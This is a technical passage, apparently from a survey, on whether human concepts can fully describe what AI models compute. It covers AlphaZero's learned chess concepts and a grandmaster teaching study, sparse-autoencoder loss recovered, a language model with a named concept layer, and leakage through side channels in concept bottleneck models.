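The researchers also predicted the network's evaluation from a weighted sum of six Stockfish concepts (material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats), passed through a function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. Material and space gained weight first. King safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000 steps, and imbalance ended with almost no weight. A second model used only the difference in the number of each type of piece, and its weights approached the values beginners learn,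 such as nine pawns for a queen.

The paper's main text reports these weights but not how accurately the concepts predict the evaluation, which the weights alone cannot show. Suppose the evaluation were the sum of material and an unnamed property that is uncorrelated with material and varies just as much. A regression on material alone would give material the right weight but explain only half the variance. The familiar piece values therefore show that AlphaZero's evaluation depends on material much as a human player's does, but not how much it depends on other things.

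Other results suggest that the concept list is missing a lot. For most concepts, the probes' accuracy rises through the early blocks and then levels off or falls. McGrath and colleagues infer that their concepts cover only the earlier part of the network's computation.

The preprint also analysed the activations without a list of concepts, by describing them as sums of a few recurring patterns. It used 36 patterns per block, or 720 in all. Some were easy to interpret, such as one in the third block that counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most patterns in the later blocks remain unexplained. This doesn't prove that people lack concepts for them, because the method may have used the wrong number of patterns, or a pattern may make sense only in terms of simpler ones from earlier blocks.

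A probe's failure does not always point to an unfamiliar concept. The researchers examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe predicted a higher score for White than Stockfish gave, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look slightly ahead during an exchange of pieces, while Stockfish relies on its search for this. The network may therefore compute something close to what Stockfish's score would be a move later, which is easy enough to describe once someone has seen the errors.

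### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people do not. They first ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions in which its activations varied.

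| | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 5% more directions than human games did, although the positions themselves were no more varied. This only hints at new concepts, because a direction may not mean anything and the count doesn't account for how much each one affects the choice of move.

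To find particular concepts, the researchers used the search. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. The researchers looked for a direction *v* in the activations that satisfies

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

where *z*ₜ⁺ are the activations *t* moves into the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ those at the same point in a rejected line. Among the directions that qualify, they chose the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. The direction should then measure something that the preferred plan increases. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality runs the other way. They searched only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because ideas that separate the two versions probably emerged late in training.

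Most of the directions found this way were useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a direction only if a set of directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than the same number of directions from human games. It removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

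"New" therefore means uncommon in human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. A grandmaster may know an idea well but seldom have the chance to play it, which is one reason to test people directly.

Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts. For each concept, they attempted four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then attempted new ones. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

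| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, scored the same on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but with eight gains, two losses and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still more than chance, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

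The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied randomly chosen AlphaZero positions, although the researchers had used such positions as a control for the student network. The grandmasters' gain may therefore partly reflect a general lesson, such as "look for the strange move". The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for strange moves routinely. They call the result a proof of concept.

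One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. A grandmaster placed a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn exposes the black king, so White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

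Players have names for every part of this plan, including the provoked weakness and the queen sacrifice. The researchers agree that the elements are known, and say their combination in these positions surprised the grandmaster. Like "striped chest and curved beak" in the earlier sparrow example, such a concept helps only a reader who could not have worked out the combination alone.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the study, describes a concept that did not transfer, which involves giving up material for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the teaching, but missed it in another afterwards. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero left its king in the centre, although most players would have moved it to safety.

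### Missing words and shared abstractions

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) states one view of these results in its title. Schut and colleagues support this view by arguing that words are tied to ideas people already have, so describing a new concept in ordinary language makes it sound like an old one, and a truly new concept may need a new word. They described one of AlphaZero's concepts as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but a player given only that phrase would have little chance of finding the right move.

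In the weaker version of this view, people lack a word for a concept but could learn it from examples and then name it. The grandmaster study gives some support to this version. In the stronger version, some concepts are impossible for any person to learn. The study cannot test this, because the researchers deliberately kept only the concepts that a weaker network could learn. The 97.6% that they discarded are not evidence for the stronger version either, since many represented familiar ideas or applied to a single position.

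Even the weaker version requires more for a concept bottleneck than the grandmasters demonstrated. They chose better moves, but nobody asked them to say whether a given concept was present in a new position. A person who can't do that can't check or correct a concept score.

On an opposing view, often called the natural abstraction hypothesis, good learners in the same environment tend to arrive at the same concepts, because those concepts are the most useful summaries of that environment. If this is right, more capable models should be easier to describe in human terms, or at least no harder.

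AlphaZero offers some support for this hypothesis too. It learned piece values close to human ones without training on any human games. The preprint also reports that human concepts developed in much the same way when the researchers retrained the network from a different random starting point.

But the training runs differed in other ways. After the Ruy Lopez opening, two of the four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave a different reply between 85% and 90%. Today's experts consider both replies equally good, so this is weak evidence against convergence. AlphaZero's play also developed differently from human play. The entropy of its first move fell from 4.32 bits to an average of 2.86 during training, while in recorded human games it rose from 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800 to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century.

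Chess may also be an unusually favourable case, because its rules are few and fixed, and some concepts follow almost directly from them. For example, anyone who plays enough games will discover that a queen is worth more than a pawn, since it has many more moves.

Language models are a less independent test because they learn from text people wrote. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) offers a theory of why human concepts should appear in them. It assumes that hidden variables with human meanings, such as tense or sentiment, generate both a passage and its next word. Under this assumption, a model trained to predict the next word learns activations that are approximately weighted sums of the log-probabilities of each variable's possible values. One activation might combine the log-probability that the passage is in the past tense with the log-probability that its tone is negative. Recovering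 the concepts then requires separating these sums into their parts.

The theory explains why simple linear methods find so many human concepts in language models. It doesn't show whether the models also use other concepts, because it starts from variables that people can interpret. Real text may contain regularities that no writer intended or noticed, and using them would help a model predict text.

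Both views could be partly right, since a model may have a core of concepts that people share and others that they do not. The completeness of the human vocabulary would then depend on how much of the model's performance comes from those other concepts.

### Loss recovered as a completeness ratio

Researchers often use an algorithm to look for concepts in a language model. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of one layer of the model. Its encoder turns the activations into scores for a large number of features. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its score and adds up the results to rebuild the activations. Training makes the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals while keeping nearly all the scores at zero for any given piece of text. People then read the passages on which a feature scores highest and try to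 describe what those passages have in common.

To test how much the features capture, researchers put the rebuilt activations in place of the originals and run the rest of the language model unchanged. They measure the log-loss on the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They also measure it with the layer's activations removed, or ablated, for instance by setting them to zero. The result is a ratio called loss recovered:

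(ablated loss − loss with rebuilt activations) / (ablated loss − original loss)

Suppose the loss is 3.0 nats with the original activations, 3.3 with the rebuilt ones and 12.0 when they are ablated. The ratio is then (12.0 − 3.3)/(12.0 − 3.0) = 8.7/9.0, or about 97%.

Loss recovered is the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues with log-loss in place of accuracy and the ablated model in place of chance. However, the completeness score allows the best possible map from concept scores back to activations, while loss recovered uses the autoencoder's own decoder, which was trained to rebuild activations, not to predict text. Another map might give a lower loss, so the result of Almudévar and Ortega implies that the rise of 0.3 nats is an upper limit on the usable information that the features lack.

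The ratio looks high partly because the baseline is so poor. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. The ablated model in the example has an even higher loss, because its later layers receive activations unlike any in training and it assigns high probability to wrong tokens. If the baseline were a model that predicted tokens by their overall frequency, with a loss of, say, 7.0 nats, the ratio would fall to 3.7/4.0, or 92.5%.

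A rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.3 nats lowers the typical probability given to the correct token, measured as a geometric mean, from 5.0% to 3.7%. If loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05, a model with a loss of 3.3 would have used only 1/1.1²⁰, or about 15%, of the compute used by a model with a loss of 3.0. So a set of features that recovers 97% of the loss could reduce a model's performance to that of one trained with about a seventh of the compute. The exact fraction depends on the scaling curve, but when small improvements require this much more compute, the rise in loss is more informative than the percentage recovered.

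Averaging the loss over all tokens can hide that a whole skill is missing. If one token in a hundred depends on an unusual ability, such as calculating a line of chess moves, and the features miss that ability entirely, the loss on those tokens might rise by 10 nats. The average loss would rise by only 0.1 nats, and loss recovered would still be about 99%. Rare skills are also where one would expect to find computation that people have no words for.

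### Features not recovered and features not understood

Loss recovered measures how well the features can replace the activations, whether or not anyone understands the features. In the example, the missing 0.3 nats come from computation that the autoencoder failed to capture. A second gap consists of features that it captured but people cannot interpret.

One could measure the second gap by keeping only the features whose descriptions people can check and setting the others to their average values. A stricter test would also replace the kept features' scores with values that a person assigns from the descriptions alone. The figures below are invented.

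| What passes through the layer | Loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 3.0 | 100% |
| All features | 3.3 | 97% |
| Only features that people can describe | 4.5 | 83% |
| The same features, scored from their descriptions | 5.1 | 77% |

The step from 3.0 to 3.3 is the first gap, and the step from 3.3 to 4.5 is the second. The last step arises because a feature's score can contain information that its description leaves out, much as concept scores leak extra information in a bottleneck model. For example, a feature described as "legal language" might have higher scores for contracts than for court rulings, and the later layers could use that difference.

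A larger autoencoder can capture more of a model's computation without making the model easier to understand. Each added feature may improve the reconstruction, but if nobody can say what the feature responds to, the computation it captures remains unexplained. AlphaZero's later blocks contain a good deal of such computation, since researchers isolated recurring patterns there and could not explain most of them.

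Better algorithms or more features may close the first gap. To close the second, people must learn a new concept, perhaps from examples as the grandmasters did, and agree on a name for it. A feature that people understand may also not matter to the model's computation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a feature can help to rebuild an activation without being a real unit in that computation.

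### Language models with a concept layer

Developers can build concepts into a model instead of looking for them after training. *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to do this in the core structure of language models, and cites 2025 work by Sun and colleagues. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs have since trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a layer of more than 33,000 named concepts.

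No list of concepts existed for text on that scale, so the team generated one automatically. Their software extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents, then merged tags with similar meanings into the final list. The team then trained a separate model to assign these concepts to passages, and used it to label over a trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing.

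The concept layer sits just before the output. An ordinary language model gives each possible token a score by multiplying the final activations *h* by that token's weights *W*_y. Steerling-8B splits *h* into a part from named concepts, a part from concepts that the model learned without names, and a residual for whatever is left, so that

score of token *y* = *h*_named · *W*_y + *h*_unnamed · *W*_y + *h*_residual · *W*_y

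A user can see exactly how much each concept adds to a token's score. They can also change the output without retraining the model by suppressing or strengthening a concept.

The sum is exact however good or bad the concepts are, because the residual includes anything they leave out. The named concepts can also make up a large part of the sum without deciding the output. Suppose the named concepts add 6 points to each of two candidate tokens, and the unnamed ones add 3 points to the first token and nothing to the second. The named concepts supply two thirds of the first token's score. But the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, and all of that difference comes from the unnamed concepts.

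Madsen and colleagues report that as they trained models with more compute, more of the prediction passed through concepts and less through the residual. The models also became better at predicting which concepts were present. A smaller residual narrows the first of the two gaps, but if unnamed concepts replace what the residual contributed, people understand no more of the prediction than before. For the question of human vocabulary, the important division is between named concepts and everything else, so the most direct measure would be the rise in loss from removing both the unnamed concepts and the residual.

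Even then, some of the named part's performance could come from leakage. Linear image models did well using a few thousand random strings as concepts, and this list is more than ten times as long. A control with shuffled concept labels would show how much of the performance depends on what the names mean.

To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, the team trained models of many sizes with and without it, over a thousandfold range of compute. They tested both the usual kind of language model, which predicts one token after another, and diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fill in masked tokens. They found that the layer shifted the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount for each kind, and concluded that the loss in performance from interpretability does not grow with scale.

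That conclusion depends on which exponents shifted. If the exponent of the loss changes, even a fixed shift makes the ratio between the two models' losses grow with compute, though perhaps very slowly. With exponents of 0.050 and 0.049, a thousand times as much compute would raise the ratio by only 0.7%.

The comparison between the finished model, Steerling-8B, and other developers' models is harder to interpret. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used two to 16 times as much training compute. Some of the shortfall probably comes from using less training compute, and some may come from the concept layer, but the benchmark results alone are not enough to separate these effects. The results also come from the model's own developer.

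The team also found that the model's internal directions for concepts matched their human labels more closely as compute increased. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this, but the training rewarded the use of those labels. AlphaZero's piece values are better evidence for the hypothesis, because nothing in its training favoured human concepts. In Steerling-8B, any computation without human names would most likely be in the unnamed part and the residual, which had no labels to match.

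## Repairing an incomplete concept set

If a concept list leaves out elbows or notched tails, developers can add the missing concepts, or they can let the model take the missing information from the photograph without naming it. These options have different drawbacks for the user.

| Repair | What goes in | What comes out | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add concepts | New concepts, with a value for every training example | A longer list that leaves out less | A short list, and the cost of annotation |
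| Add a side channel | Unnamed numbers computed from the input | Accuracy close to a black box's | An answer that follows from the named concepts alone |
| Train the side channel with corrected concepts | The same channel, plus true concept values during training | Similar accuracy, and answers that respond to corrections | An answer that follows from the named concepts alone |

Some researchers reject side channels and accept the lower accuracy of an incomplete list.

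### Adding concepts until little is missing

Suppose a list *C* gains a concept *C′* whose value depends only on the photograph. By the chain rule, the missing information falls by exactly what the new concept adds to the old ones:

I(*Y*;*X*|*C*) − I(*Y*;*X*|*C*,*C′*) = I(*Y*;*C′*|*C*)

The total gain from successive concepts therefore cannot exceed the information missing at the start. For the 80 sparrows, "striped chest" and "curved beak" left 0.67 bits missing. Adding "notched tail" gains all 0.67 bits, so no later concept can gain anything.

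Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated this process for models that classify text. Their method, CT-CBM, repeatedly searches for concepts that are both important and identifiable, and adds them to the bottleneck layer. A small language model supplies the concept labels, so the method needs neither human annotators nor a large language model and is much cheaper to run. According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier design queried GPT-4 several times for each text, which limited it to about 250 texts per dataset.

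Bhan and colleagues report that CT-CBM clearly outperforms competing methods, both in the completeness of its concept set and in how accurately it detects the concepts. But the comparison only shows which set is more complete than the others, so even the best one could still leave out a good deal.

Such a loop can stop improving the concept set while information is still missing. In the earlier example of an odd number of heads, a loop that adds one coin toss at a time would stop because no single toss would improve the result. Adding a concept that the encoder cannot detect, such as the robots' knees, also doesn't help in practice, which is a good reason to require identifiable concepts. If a language model proposes the concepts, the loop is also limited to those the model can put into words.

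A loop that adds concepts can also appear to improve the set by chance. If someone tests 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no concepts on 80 birds, the best will appear to provide about 0.1 bits of information about the species. With 8,000 birds, this false gain shrinks to about 0.001 bits. The loop should therefore measure each gain on examples it did not use to choose the concept, and stop when the gain is no larger than the estimate's error. Well before that point, the list of concepts may be too long for anyone to read.

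### Adding a side channel

In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues tested an early hybrid, a model with one extra, unnamed score. Later designs gave this extra channel more capacity. Researchers also call it a residual, because it is meant to carry information the concepts leave out.

| Design | What the channel carries | How it affects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid or residual model (2021) | Unnamed numbers | The label predictor receives them along with the concept scores |
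| Concept embedding model (2022) | Two vectors for each concept | The concept score sets the mixture of the two |
| Hybrid post-hoc model (2022) | A single number | The model adds it to the score that the concepts give a label |
| Concept memory reasoner (2024) | A choice among learned logic rules | The model applies the chosen rule to the concepts |

A concept embedding model computes a "yes" vector and a "no" vector for each concept from the photograph. It then passes on

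score × "yes" vector + (1 − score) × "no" vector

If the score for "striped chest" is 0.9, the label predictor receives 90% of the "yes" vector plus 10% of the "no" vector. If a person corrects the score to 0, the predictor receives only the "no" vector. That vector also comes from the photograph, so it can still carry information about the tail or the background. During training, the model replaces a random portion of its scores, typically a quarter, with the true values so that the label predictor learns to respond to corrections.

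*Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that extra capacity in the bottleneck makes up for missing concepts and improves the prediction, but makes the bottleneck harder to interpret. In the audit of bird models, for example, blurring a body part changed an embedding model's answer but hardly changed its displayed scores.

### Measuring reliance on the channel

In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) proposed a test that runs the model once as usual and once with the sidechannel blanked, then counts how often the answer stays the same.

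If *z* is what the channel carries, the usual prediction is

p(*y*|*x*) = Σ p(*c*|*x*) p(*z*|*x*) p(*y*|*c*,*z*)

where the sum runs over all values of *c* and *z*. To blank the channel, they replace p(*z*|*x*) with p(*z*), the average distribution over the training photographs. The concepts still come from the photograph in question, but the channel no longer depends on it. The share of answers that stay the same is the Sidechannel Independence Score. With 1,000 test photographs, the measured score is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true one at 95% confidence.

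The researchers tested five designs on two datasets. CelebA has 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with concepts such as "blond hair" that do not fully determine the label. In MNIST-Addition, the task is to add two handwritten digits, so the digits are a complete set of concepts. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on both datasets. Even when the concepts were sufficient and the label predictor was flexible enough to use them, these models relied on the channel, since nothing in their training discouraged it.

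A low score therefore doesn't prove that concepts are missing. The channel may duplicate concepts already in the set, or it may compensate for a simple label predictor. For example, a weighted sum cannot compute the exclusive-or of two concepts. But if the channel encodes "the first is true and the second is not" and "the second is true and the first is not", the predictor only has to add the two values. On MNIST-Addition, the accurate designs with linear label predictors depended wholly on the channel, and the others were independent of it but inaccurate.

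To reduce reliance on the channel, Debot and Marra penalize a model during training for changes in its predictions when the channel is blanked. With this penalty, the flexible models solved MNIST-Addition without the channel. On CelebA, a linear model that judged whether a face was young lost little accuracy, scoring 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it, and its largest weights moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as "gray hair". Models trained with the penalty also responded better to corrections. Older methods that encourage a model to use its concepts reduced its reliance on the channel less.

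The score can understate how much a model depends on the channel when one answer dominates. Suppose a model calls 90% of patients healthy, and calls everyone healthy once the channel is blanked. The score is 90%, although every diagnosis of disease depended on the channel. It would be better to report the score separately for each answer.

### Training the channel to supply what is missing

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be benign. He splits the representation of each concept into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a residual *R*ᵢ, which it leaves alone. *R* stands for all the residuals together. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

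- **Sufficiency:** I(*Y*;*R*|*C*) ≈ I(*Y*;*X*|*C*). The residuals supply all the information that the concepts lack.
- **Localization:** I(*Y*;C̄ᵢ|*R*ᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(*Y*;*C*ᵢ|*C*₋ᵢ). Changing C̄ᵢ should matter as much as the concept itself does. Here *C*₋ᵢ is the true values of the other concepts, and Ĉ₋ᵢ is their full representations, residuals included.

In the marsh with two equally common sparrows, "striped chest" carries 0.28 bits about the species, and a sharp photograph would add the remaining 0.72 bits. The table uses this example to illustrate the conditions, comparing three possible channels and assuming that the label predictor makes the best use of its input.

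| The channel carries | Bits it adds to the concept (target 0.72) | Bits the concept adds to it (target 0.28) | Answers unchanged when blanked | Effect of changing the chest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.28 | 100% | Changes the species |
| The species | 0.72 | 0 | 50% | None |
| Whether the chest is typical of the species | 0.72 | 1 | 80% | Changes the species |

A channel that carries the species gives perfect accuracy but makes the concept useless. The last channel supplies everything that is missing and leaves corrections fully effective. It still misses the localization target, because the chest adds more to this channel than the chest carries alone. Corrections depend mainly on a concept's contribution not falling too low. This example also shows that a model can respond perfectly to corrections even when its answer depends on the channel for one bird in five.

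### The loss with every concept corrected

To train such a channel, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second prediction loss. The model processes the photograph, replaces every concept score with its true value, and predicts the label from the corrected scores and the residuals:

L_int = average of −log P(*y* | true concept values, *R*)

For a fixed channel, the lowest value of this loss is H(*Y*|*C*,*R*), which equals H(*Y*|*C*) − I(*Y*;*R*|*C*). H(*Y*|*C*) doesn't depend on the model, so minimising the loss maximises the information about the label that the channel adds to the true concepts, which is the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that the label predictor can represent the right probabilities and that corrections affect only the concept part.

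Minimizing the loss does not guarantee localization. In the marsh, a channel that carries the species also reaches zero loss, the minimum. Espinosa Zarlenga expects training to avoid this because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and computing the true concept values again in the channel is unnecessary if they are already available. This argument is plausible, but it is weaker when a network can recognise a species more easily than its attributes, since carrying the species in the channel may then be the simpler solution.

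His experiments give the argument some support. He trained an ordinary network with this loss and no separate concept loss, overwriting 22 of its neurons with true concept values. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the neurons came to predict their concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 80.8%. ROC-AUC is the probability that a neuron gives a higher value to a photograph with the concept than to one without it, so random guessing would score 50%.

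### Birds with 22 concepts

The main comparison uses an incomplete version of CUB. Espinosa Zarlenga randomly kept seven of the 28 attribute groups, such as wing colour and size, which left 22 of the 112 concepts. The comparison is between a hybrid model, which had scores for these 22 concepts and 500 unnamed numbers, and an independently trained bottleneck without a channel.

| | Hybrid trained with the extra loss | Independent bottleneck |
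|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy before correction | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average concept ROC-AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| Five largest weights per species shared with an independent bottleneck | 4.31 | 4.45 (different training run) |

The accuracy gain is large, and the hybrid detects its concepts about as well as the bottleneck does. But missing concepts may not explain all of the 26-point gap. Parisini and colleagues, who also cut CUB to 22 concepts, reached 84% accuracy from the true concept values. If the two lists are similar, encoder errors cause much of the independent bottleneck's low accuracy, and the channel helps to correct for those errors as well as for missing concepts.

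The overlap in weights shows that the two models rank the concepts similarly. Without the extra loss, the hybrid shared only 2.01 of its top five weights with the bottleneck. But the overlap is weak evidence of how much the channel contributes. For example, five concepts with weights of 2 can add at most 10 points to a species' score, while 500 unnamed numbers with weights of 0.1 and values of 1 add 50. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of its input. If every unnamed number were ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller, the model's answers would be the same. Blanking the channel would test its importance more directly.

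The evidence on corrections is stronger. With 22 concepts, giving models the true concept values hardly improved their accuracy, or reduced it, in large hybrids, some jointly trained bottlenecks, and embedding models trained without random corrections. After training with the extra loss, these models did improve when given the true values. The hybrid with several concepts corrected was more accurate than the independent bottleneck with all 22 corrected, so the hybrid's channel was still adding information.

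Espinosa Zarlenga found similar patterns on four other tasks, including an animal dataset reduced to nine of its 85 attributes. There, jointly trained bottlenecks without a separate channel were more accurate than the independent one before correction, but lost accuracy as corrections overwrote the scores that carried the leaked information. On SUN, which has 717 types of scene and about 20 photographs of each, he had to switch off 75% of the channel's neurons at random during training so that the hybrid would memorise fewer examples. In general, corrections need to leave the channel intact, and training has to keep the model from relying too heavily on it.

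### The case for pure scores

Moreau and colleagues argue that leakage undermines the value of corrections, and Almudévar and colleagues add that changing a concept's score may also change unrelated information stored in it. A user who edits the score for "striped chest" could unknowingly change information about the tail.

Almudévar and colleagues therefore train each score to contain no information beyond its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, a penalty pulls the score towards 3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false, whatever else the photograph shows. The model also adds random noise to the score, which hides small differences. The penalty's weight, γ, controls how strict the training is.

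To measure the effect, they left some attributes off the concept list and tested how much the scores revealed about those attributes beyond what the true concepts did. The leakage figures below are the share of an attribute's entropy that the scores remove. "Strict" is the highest setting of γ.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strict | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
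| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the two artificial datasets, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that contain little information about it. The ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy came almost entirely from leakage, so strict training removed that accuracy along with the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the drop is not a fault, because it shows that the answers depend less on information outside the concepts. This is a fair point if the goal is for the concepts to account for the answer, but it doesn't help someone who needs the model to identify the shape.

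The results on photographs are less clear. On CIFAR-10, strict training removed hardly any of the measured leakage, so its 70.5% accuracy does not show how well the concepts work alone. The measure can also miss leakage about the label. On Shapes3D, the mildest penalty cut measured leakage from 18.1% to 2.5%, yet the model still named every shape correctly. The measure covered the colours of the floor and wall, but the scores could evidently still carry information about the shape.

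Models with purer concept scores generally responded better to corrections. Ordinary bottlenecks sometimes made more errors as people supplied more true concept values, while the minimal models improved. Mild and medium penalties worked best when people corrected only some of the concepts. On AwA2, where leakage was low from the start, all the methods responded about equally well.

### Less leakage without lost accuracy

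*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* makes the more optimistic claim that penalizing the information passed from input to concepts both reduces leakage and raises accuracy. In its main comparison on CUB, the penalty raised the accuracy of all seven designs, by 0.4 to 4.7 percentage points. A soft, jointly trained model improved from 70.8% to 72.7%, compared with 91.9% for the black box. On AwA2, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.3.

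The penalty also reduced leakage. One measure compares how well each concept's score predicts the other concepts with how well its true value predicts them, and lower is better. For the soft joint model on CUB, the penalty reduced this measure from 4.7 to 2.0 with the full concept list. With the most informative half of the concepts removed, it reduced the measure from 16.3 to 13.3, still far above the 4.7 of the unpenalised model with the full list.

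These results do not show that concept scores can be kept pure without losing accuracy when concepts are missing. The 112 majority-vote concepts of CUB are complete, and removing leakage from a complete set need not reduce accuracy. The paper also tests the model with half of the concepts removed, but reports only leakage for that setting, not accuracy.

It is also unclear whether the penalty works as intended. In the soft joint model, the concepts held more information about the input with the penalty than without it. The paper attributes this to the ordinary model compressing too much and losing useful features. Accuracy on CUB stayed between 72.2% and 72.9% as the penalty's weight varied from 0.1 to 0.9. The penalised models, unlike the ordinary ones, also add random noise to their concept scores, so some of the benefit may come from the noise. Testing a model with the noise but no penalty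 would show how much.

The leakage figures for the other datasets need checking. AwA2 and CUB have identical figures for two of the unpenalised designs, and every average for aPY, a third dataset, is within 0.1 of the corresponding AwA2 average. Different datasets are unlikely to agree this closely.

The penalised models responded better to corrections. On CUB, the penalty raised the soft joint model's accuracy, averaged over different numbers of corrected groups, from 54.4% to about 65%. But when the researchers replaced 64 of the 112 concepts with random ones, the ordinary model did slightly better, at 32.1% compared with 30.5% and 29.3% for the two versions of the penalty. The advantage therefore depends on a reasonably good concept list.

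### What a user can conclude from the concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that nobody can fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concept scores, but replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete concept list, even one that doesn't leak. This reply doesn't distinguish between explaining a bird's species and explaining the model's answer. An incomplete list cannot fully explain why a bird belongs to its species. But if a bottleneck has hard scores and no side channel, the displayed values completely determine the model's answer, right or wrong. With a side channel, they no longer do, so a user cannot fully explain the answer from them.

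Suppose a hybrid model adds up points for each species. The concepts put Savannah ahead by 2 points and the channel puts Le Conte's ahead by 3, so the model answers "Le Conte's". If a user corrects the chest concept and this adds 1.5 points for Savannah, the answer changes to "Savannah". If the channel had put Le Conte's ahead by 6 points, the same correction would not have changed the answer. A user who sees only the concepts cannot tell which case applies.

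The user can still check whether each displayed concept is true of the bird, and can change a concept to see how that affects the answer. But correct concepts are no longer good evidence of a correct answer. On CUB with 22 concepts, the accuracies of the hybrid and the independent bottleneck differ by 26 percentage points, so the two must disagree on at least 26% of the photographs. When the hybrid is right and the bottleneck is wrong, the displayed concepts often don't explain the hybrid's answer well.

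Corrections can still work well if they leave the channel intact and the model was trained with true concept values. The experiments took those values from the datasets, so they do not show how well the method works when people make mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can severely weaken corrections when the images differ from those in training. The channel may then carry misleading evidence, such as a familiar background, that correcting concepts cannot remove.

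These limits are a good reason for a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis by listed findings to prefer a model without a channel, if its accuracy is acceptable. The hybrid is better for someone who mainly wants the right species. Its developers could make it more informative by showing its usual answer next to the one it gives with the channel blanked. When the two answers differ, the user knows that the named concepts were not enough, and those photographs are a good place to look for concepts to add.
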